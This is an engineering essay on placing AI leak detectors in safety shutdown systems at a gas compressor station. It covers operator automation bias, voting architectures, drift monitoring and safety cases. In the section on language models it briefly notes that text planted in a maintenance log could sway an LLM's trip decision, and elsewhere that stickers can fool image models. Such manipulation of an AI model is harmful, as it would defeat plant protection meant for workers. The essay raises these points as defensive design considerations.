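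*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that a reliable aid made 36 participants more accurate on a difficult task, but an unreliable one did not. Neither aid made a difference on an easy task. If a leak detector drifts out of calibration, operators may have no more protection than they had before it was installed, while the company still counts on it in its risk assessment.

An operator who may have to evacuate a building because of a gas leak has stronger reasons to be careful than someone answering tutoring questions online. A control-room experiment with deliberately wrong AI advice would be fairly cheap to run on a simulator like the one of the formaldehyde plant, and would be more useful than another experiment in which the advice is always right.

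### Is the operator a separate layer of protection?

Because the leak detector and the operator who relies on it do not fail independently, the correct calculation is

P(both miss the leak) = P(AI misses) × P(operator misses, given that the AI has missed)

A company that used the standard figure of 0.1 for the operator would calculate that the AI and the operator both miss 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of leaks. But in the example, the operator fails to notice 80% of the leaks that the AI misses, so the true figure is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, eight times as high. The company would claim that the operator reduces missed leaks by a factor of ten, when the real factor is 1.25.

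An average success rate hides this problem. The same operator acts on 90% of the leaks the AI detects. Because the AI detects most leaks, the operator's overall success rate is 86.5%, which looks respectable. But the operator's value as a second layer depends on the failure rate for leaks the AI misses, and almost no plant will have data on that.

An operator's check is not fully independent of the AI, partly because both rely on the same information. If a microphone fails, the hiss is missing from both the AI's input and the recording the operator plays back. Flehmig and colleagues use the same hydrogen sensors for their AI forecast and the conventional emergency shutdown, so a bad sensor could both mislead the operator and disable the shutdown. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that AI diagnosis is sensitive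 to false signals from faulty instruments. At Three Mile Island, an AI that relied on the valve signal would have made the same error as the operators, who thought the valve was closed.

Some leaks are also hard for anyone to find. A thin plume barely shows against a pale sky, so a camera model and a tired person can both miss it.

The AI's opinion also changes what the operator looks for, which makes the operator's judgment more dependent on the AI's. The tutoring experiment isolates this effect quite well. People who saw wrong AI suggestions made more mistakes than people who answered the same questions without suggestions, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain the difference.

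If the company gives operators a separate gas detector, it would therefore also need to show that they use it to find leaks when the AI raises no alarm. Asking a second person to look at the same screen would add much less, since both people would see the same image and the same AI result.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Human-AI teams given explanations were no more accurate than those shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

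More encouragingly, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones when they were shown the reasoning behind them. Participants in simulated missions chose between a plan that the automation recommended and an alternative. The researchers measured accuracy separately from participants' general tendency to agree, so an explanation that merely persuaded people would not have counted as an improvement. Adding the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy.

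The two results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An operator can check a marked plume against the unprocessed image, but has no similar way to check a sentence stating that the sound "resembles escaping gas". Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* that the effects of explanations on performance and workload were still not fully understood. Cho and Lee propose a nuclear plant display that shows several possible diagnoses with the reasons for each, the time left before a trip, and a check for faulty instruments. The instrument check is particularly important because a faulty instrument could mislead both the AI and the operator. Their paper covers the display's design, so its effect on operators remains to be tested.

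Some experimental evidence supports showing people an AI system's recommendation only after they have made their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants with help from an AI system that made mistakes. Incorrect AI support harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging a case than when they saw it afterwards. The participants were laypeople judging court cases, so the result may not apply to trained operators responding to a gas leak.

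At the compressor station, it is hard to withhold the AI's judgement until the operator has recorded their own, because the alarm itself reveals that the AI has detected a leak. The control room could instead send neutral requests to inspect a station's images, including some from stations where the AI has detected nothing. There is enough time for this with the slow leak, but not with the fast one.

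Drills could address the lack of practice. Airports run similar drills by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. Only 1.8% of the leak detector's alarms are real, but if the company added six realistic leak drills a year, about 53% of the alarms an operator saw would call for a shutdown. Operators would have to respond to every drill as if it were real, with only the final command to the valves blocked. Otherwise they may learn to assume that a convincing alarm is a drill.

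Some of the drills should contain AI errors, such as a recorded leak with the AI's alarm suppressed, because a real missed leak happens only once in 200 years. They also need to include correct alarms, because an operator who cancels everything would get a perfect score in a drill made up entirely of false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. So far, the case for these drills rests mostly on reasoning, because the 98 drills in process plants tested whether operators could carry out a known response, and the formaldehyde experiments never gave them a wrong response.

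Better alarms have the most direct evidence from a process plant. Amazu and colleagues found that during the alarm flood, people with prioritised alarms failed less often and kept the reactor under control for longer than those with the basic system, but their adjustments were less accurate. Prioritisation made little difference in the two easier upsets. The researchers ran dozens of comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance. The result for failures is not strong enough to rule out chance, but the result for time under control is more convincing.

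Prioritising alarms is also comparatively cheap, and it doesn't depend on the AI being right. At the compressor station, engineers could give the leak alarm its own sound and place on the screen, and group the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that follow every compressor trip under a single heading. They would have to check each group carefully, because a low-pressure alarm usually means only that the compressor has stopped, but it can also mean that the pipe has broken. The designers of the Three Mile Island control room recognised the danger of too many alarms before the plant was built, but never resolved it.

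## Which architectures limit how much the AI must be trusted?

Operators catch only some of an AI system's mistakes, and they are least likely to catch a leak it misses. Engineers can limit the harm by pairing the AI with conventional equipment that still protects the plant when the AI is wrong. How much protection that equipment must provide depends on where the AI is placed and what its output can change.

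### How close is the AI to the safety function?

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that provides information rather than requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

The text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted for India, gives each AI system a usage level that describes how close it is to the safety function. The compressor station could have AI at every level:

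| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The leak detector closes the valves |
| A2 | In the safety system, but without making its decisions | A model checks whether a gas detector is faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps engineers write the trip logic |
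| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model helps engineers write a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model sets compressor speeds, which changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model estimates fuel costs from a copy of the data |

TR 5469 also sorts AI into three technology classes, according to how far existing safety methods apply. Engineers can use existing standards to develop and review Class I AI, such as a simple linear formula with parameters set by hand. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. A product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

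At levels A1 to C, engineers can treat Class I AI much like other safety software. Class II needs extra requirements for its usage level, and there is no accepted method for Class III. At level D, existing methods are sufficient for all three classes because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. The classification allows a model to keep learning while in use only at level D.

A leak detector that closes the valves by itself is at level A1, and its neural network is in Class II or III. Which class applies depends on whether the extra methods are convincing, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same network.

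The easiest way to avoid this problem is to move the AI further from the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecast at level D because it only advises operators. They call this their own interpretation of TR 5469, and it is open to question because the forecast is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid an emergency shutdown. TR 5469 lists AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C. At that level, a Class II model would have to meet extra requirements and could not keep learning in use.

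Flehmig and colleagues also write that data-driven models cannot achieve the low failure rates that safety functions require. That is probably right for the stricter integrity levels, but SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, so an AI that misses 5% of leaks would be within the limit. However, it is difficult to prove that the miss rate is 5% and will stay there.

### Which standards are changing?

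ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in preparation and will have three parts. The first contains requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. This part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Companies will have to use it together with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part offers guidance, and a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

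The third part gives examples of application. ISO/IEC closed the committee ballot on it on 11 April 2026.

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, is also getting a new edition, the first since 2010. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The IEC draft of the part on hardware and system design adds requirements on diagnostic functions and on common cause failures, in which one cause makes several components fail. The requirements on common cause failures are especially relevant to a plant that combines an AI with a conventional detector.

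### The reference architecture, part by part

TR 5469 suggests three ways to protect a plant from an AI's errors: a simple backup, limits on what the AI can do, and several channels that vote. Myklebust and colleagues show how the three could be combined inside a safety function, where a conventional trip has only a logic solver.

At the compressor station, the AI would use images and sound to report whether there is a leak. A voter would combine this result with those of other channels, such as the fixed gas detectors, and a limiter would keep the combined output within a safe range. A supervisor would monitor the AI and could switch control to a backup. The backup only needs to bring the plant to a safe state, so engineers can build it from conventional logic and test it thoroughly.

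A limiter adds little if the AI can only trip or not trip. It might restrict the AI to shutdown sequences that engineers have approved and prevent it from restarting a compressor. Limits matter more when an AI controls something continuous, such as compressor speed, and they have to allow for delay. As an invented example, suppose a pipe's pressure limit is 80 bar, the pressure can rise by half a bar a second, and the backup takes six seconds to stop the rise. The backup must take over at 77 bar or below, because the pressure could rise another 3 bar even if the backup works perfectly. Control engineers use a method called barrier functions to calculate such boundaries in more complicated systems. If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than follow the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from the AI.

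The supervisor can check the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal activity. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement in which guards monitor a machine-learning sensor for signs that it has failed or is outside its intended environment. This arrangement is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants because it limits which parts of a system need a high level of trust, though engineers then have to trust the guards instead of the sensor.

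Guards work much better for an AI that controls something than for one that detects something. A pressure gauge will show when an AI has driven the pressure too high. But an AI that misses a leak reports "no leak", the same output it gives when there is no leak, so a guard could recognise the error only if it could detect the leak itself. A guard can still detect a fogged lens, a dead microphone or an image unlike anything in the training data. It should not rely on the AI's confidence, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

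If fog blinds the cameras on 50 nights a year (again an invented figure), a supervisor that trips the station each time would cause 50 shutdowns. A better backup would usually be to keep the station running with the fixed gas detectors and send a technician with a portable one. The company would need to choose this backup in advance, and it would be acceptable only if the remaining protection were good enough without the AI.

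### Does an independent safety function make the AI harmless?

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that engineers worry too much about making the AI itself safe. For plants with an independent safety function, they recommend giving the AI ordinary control and keeping the old control logic as a backup. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the plant's state and decides which one has control. If these controls fail, the safety function stops the plant. They conclude that the AI's mistakes are then a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, and that the company only has to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function.

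This is convincing as long as the AI doesn't make demands on the trip much more frequent. In the gas vessel example, there was one demand in 100 years and the trip failed on one demand in 200, so the vessel would burst once in 20,000 years. If an AI controller caused a demand every year, the vessel would burst once in 200 years, even if nothing interfered with the trip. Winther and Fredriksen expect the monitor to prevent frequent demands, but then safety partly depends on the monitor.

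If a plant has no independent safety function, the company must also show that the monitor will hand over to the old control logic before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old logic can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

Winther and Fredriksen also doubt that AI inside safety functions will have much practical value. For example, they argue that cars don't need AI to stay in their lanes or avoid collisions, because a cable in the road could do the first and radar with simple rules could do the second. It is harder to do without AI for gas leaks, because a station with only conventional detectors would still miss some of them.

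### Who gets a vote?

The compressor station could use both kinds of detector and combine their outputs by voting. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI fails on 5% of demands, a conventional gas detector fails on 1%, and a tenth of the gas detector's failures have a cause that also makes the AI fail, such as a leak behind a wall where neither can sense it.

Both channels then fail for a shared reason on 0.1% of demands. The detector fails for separate reasons on another 0.9%, and the AI on another 4.9%. These separate failures coincide on about 0.009 × 0.049 = 0.044% of demands. If either channel may trip the station,

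missed shutdowns = 0.1% + 0.044% ≈ 0.14%

If both channels must agree, a failure of either one is enough to prevent the trip, so

missed shutdowns = 5% + 1% − 0.14% ≈ 5.9%

For wrong trips, suppose the AI raises 5.3 false alarms a year, as before, and the detector raises one in ten years. If a tenth of the detector's false alarms coincide with one from the AI, the arrangements compare as follows:

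| Arrangement | Missed shutdowns | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5% | 5.3 a year |
| Detector alone | 1% | 1 in 10 years |
| Either may trip | 0.14% | 5.4 a year |
| Both must agree | 5.9% | 1 in 100 years |

If either the AI or the detector can trip the station on its own, missed shutdowns fall to about a seventh of the rate with the detector alone, but the station trips by mistake more than five times a year. If both must agree, mistaken trips almost disappear, but the station misses nearly six times as many leaks as it would without the AI.

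Shared failures account for about 70% of the missed shutdowns when either channel may trip. Multiplying 5% by 1% would give 0.05%, about a third of the correct figure. If half, instead of a tenth, of the detector's failures were shared, the station would miss about 0.52% of leaks, and the AI would only halve the detector's failure rate.

The AI helps much more if the conventional detection is poor. Hilditch and McNay found that fixed detection systems offshore missed 36% of major releases. If the station's detector were that bad, and the AI still shared a tenth of its failures, letting either channel trigger a shutdown would reduce missed shutdowns from 36% to about 4%.

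No simple voting rule for two channels reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Letting either channel stop the machine can reduce missed dangers, and requiring both to agree can reduce false alarms. Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, describe a prototype workshop that monitors machine guards with cameras and radio tags. They write that combining the two makes the system better at recognising both danger and safety, because both would have to fail together to produce a wrong diagnosis. Under either rule, that can be true of only one kind of error.

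A station with two conventional detectors and the AI can compromise by shutting down when any two of the three detect a leak. If a tenth of each detector's failures come from a cause that defeats all three channels, and their other failures are independent, the station misses about 0.2% of leaks. A false alarm from the AI can't stop the station unless a detector also raises an alarm. If the AI stops detecting leaks altogether, both detectors have to detect a leak to trigger a shutdown, and the share of leaks missed rises to about 1.9%.

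In this arrangement, the AI mainly prevents wrong trips. Without it, two detectors that could each trip the station would miss only about 0.11% of leaks, but every false alarm from either would shut the station down.

### Adding shutdowns and preventing them

The safety argument for the AI depends heavily on whether it can only add shutdowns or can also prevent them. Suppose the AI breaks and never reports a leak again. If either the AI or the conventional detector can trip the station alone, the detector still catches 99% of leaks, as it did before the company installed the AI. If both must agree, the station can no longer trip on a gas leak, and the fault may go unnoticed until a leak occurs.

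The AI could also fail in the opposite way and report a leak all the time. If either channel can trip the station, the station can't run, which is expensive but obvious within a minute. If a trip requires both channels, the detector alone effectively determines whether the station trips, as before.

If the AI can only add shutdowns, the company has to show that the AI can't interfere with the conventional trip and that the plant can tolerate wrong shutdowns, including the hazards of stopping and restarting. It doesn't have to prove that the AI catches 95% of leaks. If the AI can also prevent shutdowns, the company has to prove how often it would block one during a real leak. Suppose the company tolerates missing 2% of the shutdowns that are needed, and the detector's failures already account for half of those misses. The AI could then block at most about another 1%, and real leaks are too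 rare to provide much evidence that it would stay within that limit.

The weaker argument is enough only if the company takes no credit for the AI's risk reduction. A manager who sees that the two channels together miss 0.14% of leaks may want to save money by testing the conventional detector half as often. If that doubled the detector's failure rate and the AI stopped working without anyone noticing, the station would miss 2% of leaks instead of 1%. TR 5469 makes a similar distinction by placing AI at level C if it clearly provides extra risk reduction and its failure doesn't affect whether the risk is acceptable. An AI that can trigger additional shutdowns but is given no credit for them could arguably qualify, even though it acts by itself.

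Conventional detectors cause some wrong trips, so an AI that checks each trip before the valves close could save a company a lot of money. But this use often needs the strongest safety argument, because the AI could also block a real trip. A safer design would let the AI only delay the trip briefly, after which the trip would go ahead unless a person cancelled it. Engineers would subtract the allowed delay from the process safety time in advance.

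### What independence requires

All these calculations assume that the AI can't disable the conventional detector and that few causes can disable both the AI and the detector. Engineers have to make these assumptions true in the wiring, the network and the maintenance schedule.

An AI with its own cameras and microphones does not lose its input when a gas detector fails. The shared sensors in the hydrogen design by Flehmig and colleagues are cheaper. They are reasonable for an AI that acts as an adviser, but not for one that acts as a separate voting channel. Using a second AI as the other channel would help less than it seems if both were trained on the same recordings. TR 5469 recommends that the channels differ in development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

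The two channels should also have separate power supplies and, where possible, different maintenance staff. A failure of the AI's computer should not slow down the safety controller.

Networks need particular care because attackers can use them to reach safety controllers, as happened in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attackers' malware, known as Triton, could reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the attack. The case involved no AI, but it showed that attackers will target the last layer of protection and can reach it through a computer with permission to change it.

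Anyone who took control of an AI with write access to the trip settings could raise the gas level at which the station trips, and the AI could also do so by mistake. The AI should therefore have no way to change trip settings, switch on a bypass or load software onto the safety controller. It can receive copies of sensor readings through a one-way data link.

The AI needs to send only one yes-or-no signal to trip the station, and a pair of electrical contacts can carry it. The prototype by Di Paco and colleagues, which has a lathe and a robot arm, works roughly this way. Its AI module applies rules written by experts to what the cameras and radio tags detect. While the module is working and detects no danger, it keeps a signal switched on. If the signal stops, or the module's two output channels differ, the lathe's safety controller stops the machines. Relays separate the module's circuits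 from those of the machines, so a short circuit in one can't damage the other. The robot's collaborative mode, in which people work beside it, is unavailable while the AI is switched off.

The prototype was still in testing, and its wiring is the most relevant part here. If the AI at the compressor station were connected in a similar way, an intruder who took it over could only cause a false trip or suppress a correct one from the AI. The gas detectors would still work in either case. However, if losing the AI's signal tripped the station, every restart of the AI's computer would trip it too. Engineers could avoid this by using separate signals for "leak" and "AI working". Losing the "AI working" signal would alert the operator and start the agreed substitute measures.

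Separate wiring does not protect the images and sound the AI receives. Researchers have fooled image models by putting stickers on physical objects, without needing access to the software. Someone who did this at the station might hide a leak from the camera, which is another reason to keep a detector that measures the gas directly.

### Monitoring, drift and updates

An AI can pass every test before installation and still get worse later. Myklebust and colleagues therefore present Flehmig's extension of the reference architecture, which adds two components. A monitoring component tracks the AI's inputs, internal activity and outputs, and reports to a human supervisor. An updating component retrains and retests the model when the supervisor asks. In TR 5469 the supervisor may be a machine, but Flehmig wants a person in that role so that people will trust the system.

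That division of work is sensible for decisions that can take hours or days, such as whether to keep a deteriorating model in service. It can't protect the station during a leak that gives a person only two seconds to act, so checks needed within seconds have to be automatic.

The hydrogen design by Flehmig and colleagues includes such a check, an input guard that uses rules written by a human expert to find missing values, wrong formats and sensors stuck at one reading. A monitoring component looks for inputs unlike the training data. This would be useful because the model seriously underestimated leaks above 1 gram a second, for which it had few examples. Seven neural networks estimate each leak rate, and strong disagreement between them is another warning. That warning may fail if all seven learned from the same sparse data and make the same mistake. The researchers have not yet implemented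 the guard or the monitoring component, so neither has test results.

Drift takes two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because a new microphone has a different sensitivity or the winter light is lower than in the training images. In concept drift, the meaning of the inputs changes. If the company installs a valve that hisses during normal operation, a sound that used to indicate a leak no longer does.

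Engineers can detect many kinds of data drift without waiting for a leak by recording normal inputs when the AI goes into service and regularly comparing recent inputs with that record. Suppose the average background noise at the station is 70 decibels and typically varies by 1 decibel from day to day. If the days were independent, the weekly average would vary by only about 0.4 decibels. If someone moves a compressor and the weekly average rises to 73, the change is far too large to be chance. The comparison doesn't show whether the AI now misses more leaks, and some changes in the weather would also produce a large difference, so somebody has to investigate.

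Counting errors is a more direct check, but it is slow. The expected rate is 5.3 false alarms a year, and chance alone would produce ten or more in about one year out of 23. The false alarm rate could therefore double without anyone recognising it for a year or longer. Missed leaks are even harder to count because there is only one real leak in ten years.

The best solution is probably to create test leaks, much as technicians routinely test a shutdown valve. They could release compressed nitrogen through a small nozzle to test the microphones, but a camera that detects methane would need a different test. Suppose they make ten releases a month at varied positions and withdraw the AI if it misses three or more. An AI that still misses 5% of leaks would fail about 1% of the time. One that had drifted to missing 40% would fail 83% of the time, so the company would probably discover the problem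 within a month. These percentages assume that the test releases resemble real leaks and that each miss is independent of the others.

When a test fails, the AI should lose its authority to trip the station until engineers know why the test failed. If the AI could only add shutdowns and the company did not count on it to reduce risk, the station can keep running with its conventional protection. If the company did count on the AI, it should treat the withdrawal like a bypass, with a time limit and substitute measures.

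Sometimes the repair only requires cleaning a lens. If the plant has changed, engineers have to collect new recordings and retrain the model. TR 5469 points out that updates also bring risks, because someone has to decide when it is safe to install one and notice if the installation has failed. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends strict control of changes to the program, data, outside software libraries and AI development tools. Without that control, engineers may be unable to work out why version 8 misses a leak that version 7 detected.

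An updated model needs new approval before it regains its authority. A company with twenty stations would also be wise to install it at one station first and keep the old version ready, since a bad update could otherwise stop the whole pipeline.

### Why not use a language model?

Lack of ability is not the main reason to keep large language models out of the trip decision. They can interpret images, read procedures and reason about unfamiliar situations, so they may seem better suited than a small leak classifier to judging a strange alarm.

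A safety function must give one of a few defined outputs within a fixed time. A language model produces text, can give different answers to the same question, and has a response time that varies with how long it reasons. Many models also run in a distant data centre, so the trip would depend on an internet connection. The enormous range of possible inputs makes testing harder, and anyone who can insert text into a maintenance log that the model reads may be able to influence its decision. Under TR 5469, a language model with authority to trip the plant would be at level A1 and, with present methods, most likely in Class III. Official guidance also expresses scepticism about giving language models this role.

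Engineers could remove some of these obstacles by running a fixed version of the model on a computer at the station, restricting its answers to "trip" or "don't trip", and having conventional logic take over if no answer arrived in time. They would still need to show how often the model fails on real demands, and they would need methods that assessors accept as sufficient for Class II. With these changes, the company would be using a very large model just to classify leaks, and a small model trained for that purpose would be faster and easier to test.

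A language model is easier to justify during development, where it could draft the trip logic or suggest leak scenarios that the engineers have overlooked. This would put it at level B1 or B2, where its mistakes can still reach the plant, but engineers have weeks to review and test its work before anyone's safety depends on it.

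## What must a safety case for an AI shutdown argue?

Suppose the company that runs the compressor station lets either the AI or a conventional gas detector trip the station. The company still has to convince people who did not design this arrangement that it is safe enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

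A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shutdown valve closes within 50 seconds". The evidence might be the closing times from twelve monthly tests. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, for example that the tests used the same command signal and gas pressure as a real trip. An assumption is something the case relies on without proof, such as a normal air supply to the valve. In a large case, engineers break the top claim into smaller ones until they can check each one against evidence. They often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

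### Why complying with a standard is not enough

For a conventional trip, the standard already contains much of the argument. Its design rules and tests are based on decades of experience with valves and controllers and are known to keep failures rare, so a company that follows them can reasonably claim that its trip is reliable.

Nobody has comparable experience with learned models in trips. Whether a neural network recognises a leak in snow depends on its training data, so a company could review every line of the program that runs the network, as a software standard might require, and still not know whether it will. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues conclude in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that the established assurance methods for conventional software don't apply to machine learning, because developers build the two in completely different ways.

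*Assurance 2.0* (2020) described older styles of safety case as "floundering" when engineers applied them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that a classical case relies on a precise specification, known hazards and a design that stays fixed after approval. The leak detector is easier to make a case for than the generative models they mainly discuss, because it has one task and engineers can freeze it. But it still has no complete specification, so the company has to make the argument itself.

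### The station's case, level by level

With illustrative numbers, the top claim might be "When gas leaks slowly in the compressor building, the station closes its valves within 20 minutes at least 99 times out of 100, and it trips without a leak at most six times a year." This claim doesn't cover fast leaks, which allow only ten seconds to respond and need a quicker safety function with its own safety case. The company would also have to justify up to six false trips a year, including the restarts and the effect on customers.

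Seven claims support the top one:

| Claim | Main evidence | Doubt most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the company knows how missed leaks, wrong trips and restarts can hurt people | A hazard analysis by engineers, operators and maintenance staff | The analysis covers one station, but a bad update trips all twenty |
| Operating conditions: the station stays within the conditions the AI can handle | A list of weather, light, noise and operating modes, checked against a year of site recordings | Nobody listed a hired generator running beside a microphone |
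| Data: the examples represent the leaks that could occur | Records of each example's source, and coverage by leak size, place and weather | Most examples are staged releases from a nozzle, and a cracked weld sounds different |
| Model: the AI meets its limits on missed leaks and false alarms | Tests on recordings the developers never saw | The test recordings come from the same releases as the training recordings |
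| Architecture: the AI can't disable the gas detector, and few leaks escape both | Wiring inspections, deliberate faults and test releases | One wall hides a leak from both |
| Human role: staff use the substitute measures when the AI is out of service, and check for a leak before restarting | Unannounced drills, and records of restarts and bypasses | Staff skip the checks when customers need gas |
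| Operation over time: the other claims stay true | Monthly test releases and a log of changes | A contractor alters the plant without telling the AI's engineers |

Most of these claims need supporting claims of their own. The architecture claim, for instance, depends on how the station divides up its permitted failures. A valve that seizes once a century on average and is tested yearly fails on about 0.5% of demands, which leaves 0.5% for leaks that both the AI and the detector miss. In the earlier voting example, they both miss about 0.14% of leaks, well within the limit. But if half of the detector's misses, instead of a tenth, had a cause that also made the AI miss the leak, the figure would be 0.52%. The top claim would then be false even though the AI and the detector each performed as claimed.

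Separate test reports for the AI and the gas detectors would not show whether both miss the same leaks, so the company needs direct evidence of this. Engineers could release test gas where both are most likely to fail, such as behind walls and downwind of the detectors.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns the model. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages ends with a standard argument pattern, which engineers fill in with their own evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

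In stage 1, engineers decide what the system needs from the machine-learning component, whatever technology it uses. For example, a car might have to detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, and falsely detect one in fewer than 1% of frames. Engineers can relax such requirements if conventional equipment provides a backup. They also have to consider human oversight, including automation bias. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so the company has to justify those elsewhere in the safety case. The company also can't reuse another system's error limits, because a false reading in 1% of cases would give the compressor station 5,256 false readings a year.

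Stage 2 turns these needs into measurable requirements for the model's performance and its robustness, meaning how well it performs when conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues combine the car's requirements into one accuracy score of at least 0.90, but warn that a single number is rarely enough and that engineers must show the original requirements still hold. For the leak detector, separate limits on missed leaks and false alarms would be safer, because a model that avoids false alarms by missing leaks could still get a good combined score.

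Stage 3 concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from Germany, for example, may be less relevant in Britain because they may include road signs that don't exist there. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The car example lists six features of the weather, light and surroundings, each with three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Engineers divide the data into a development set, a set for the developers' own tests and a verification set that they keep from the developers.

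In stage 4, developers train candidate models and log the reasons for their choices. Several candidates may meet the requirements but differ in their balance of missed signs and false alarms. At the station, the company's own ratio of the cost of a missed leak to the cost of a wrong trip should guide the choice between them.

Stage 5 is verification, which has to be independent of development. Testers use deliberately difficult examples, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can also add artificial fog to images until the model fails, then compare that amount of fog with what they expect on the road. For some models, engineers can prove mathematically that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer, but the proof methods don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

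Stage 6 covers deployment. A small computer in the plant may store the model's parameters less precisely than the developers' machine, so engineers repeat the tests on the final equipment. They also record their assumptions about the sensors and surroundings, and how they will notice if one stops being true.

Teams have completed the whole AMLAS process for real designs. Paterson and colleagues describe a safety case for a wildfire alert system with the same two main hazards as the leak detector: missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a car's emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. These examples don't show whether following the process prevents accidents.

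Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, criticise the method as laborious, largely manual and not fully suited to models that keep learning in use. The last problem does not affect a leak detector that does not learn in use. Software that learns by trial and error, like Le and Stadler's agent for rebooting plant processes, needs a different version of the method, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) sets out.

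### How good does the model have to be?

AMLAS requires a performance target but gives no general formula for it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a camera system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a No Entry sign. The aircraft's safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs. A neural network examines 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images.

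If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, the result is almost exactly the permitted 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A very strict limit for the system thus becomes an achievable one for the network, which may miss one image in ten.

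The method's weak point is its assumption that misses on successive images are independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign resemble each other, and argues that engineers may assume independence to set the target but not to verify that the system meets it. In the extreme case where all 12 images give the same result, a network that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Testers therefore have to measure how often the system misses a sign over a whole approach. The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

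Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more generally to methods that treat software errors like random hardware failures. Software fails because of flaws in its design, and measuring a failure rate does little to uncover them. Pai, like Adelard, treats a model's errors as random because they have a long-run frequency when the inputs vary. Both points are valid. The company can use a failure rate to judge whether the model is good enough on average, but not to find out that the AI misses every leak from one particular flange. The safety case therefore needs a numerical target and a separate search for such flaws.

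For the leak detector, it is simpler to start from whole leaks. The station may fail to detect 0.5% of them, and 0.1% escape both the AI and the gas detector for a shared reason. The detector misses another 0.9%. If the AI misses a share q of those, the requirement is

0.1% + 0.9% × q ≤ 0.5%

so q can be as high as 44%. The AI could miss more than four leaks in ten and the station would still meet its target. The limit on wrong trips is much tighter for this model. Six a year allows about one false reading in 90,000, and the AI produces one in 100,000. If the developers spent a year raising the AI's detection rate from 95% to 97%, they would add very little to the safety case.

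This result depends on a good gas detector. If the detector missed 36% of leaks, as fixed systems did with major releases offshore, and the AI caught all but a tenth of those, 3.6% of all leaks would still go undetected and the station would exceed its limit.

### Trying to defeat the case

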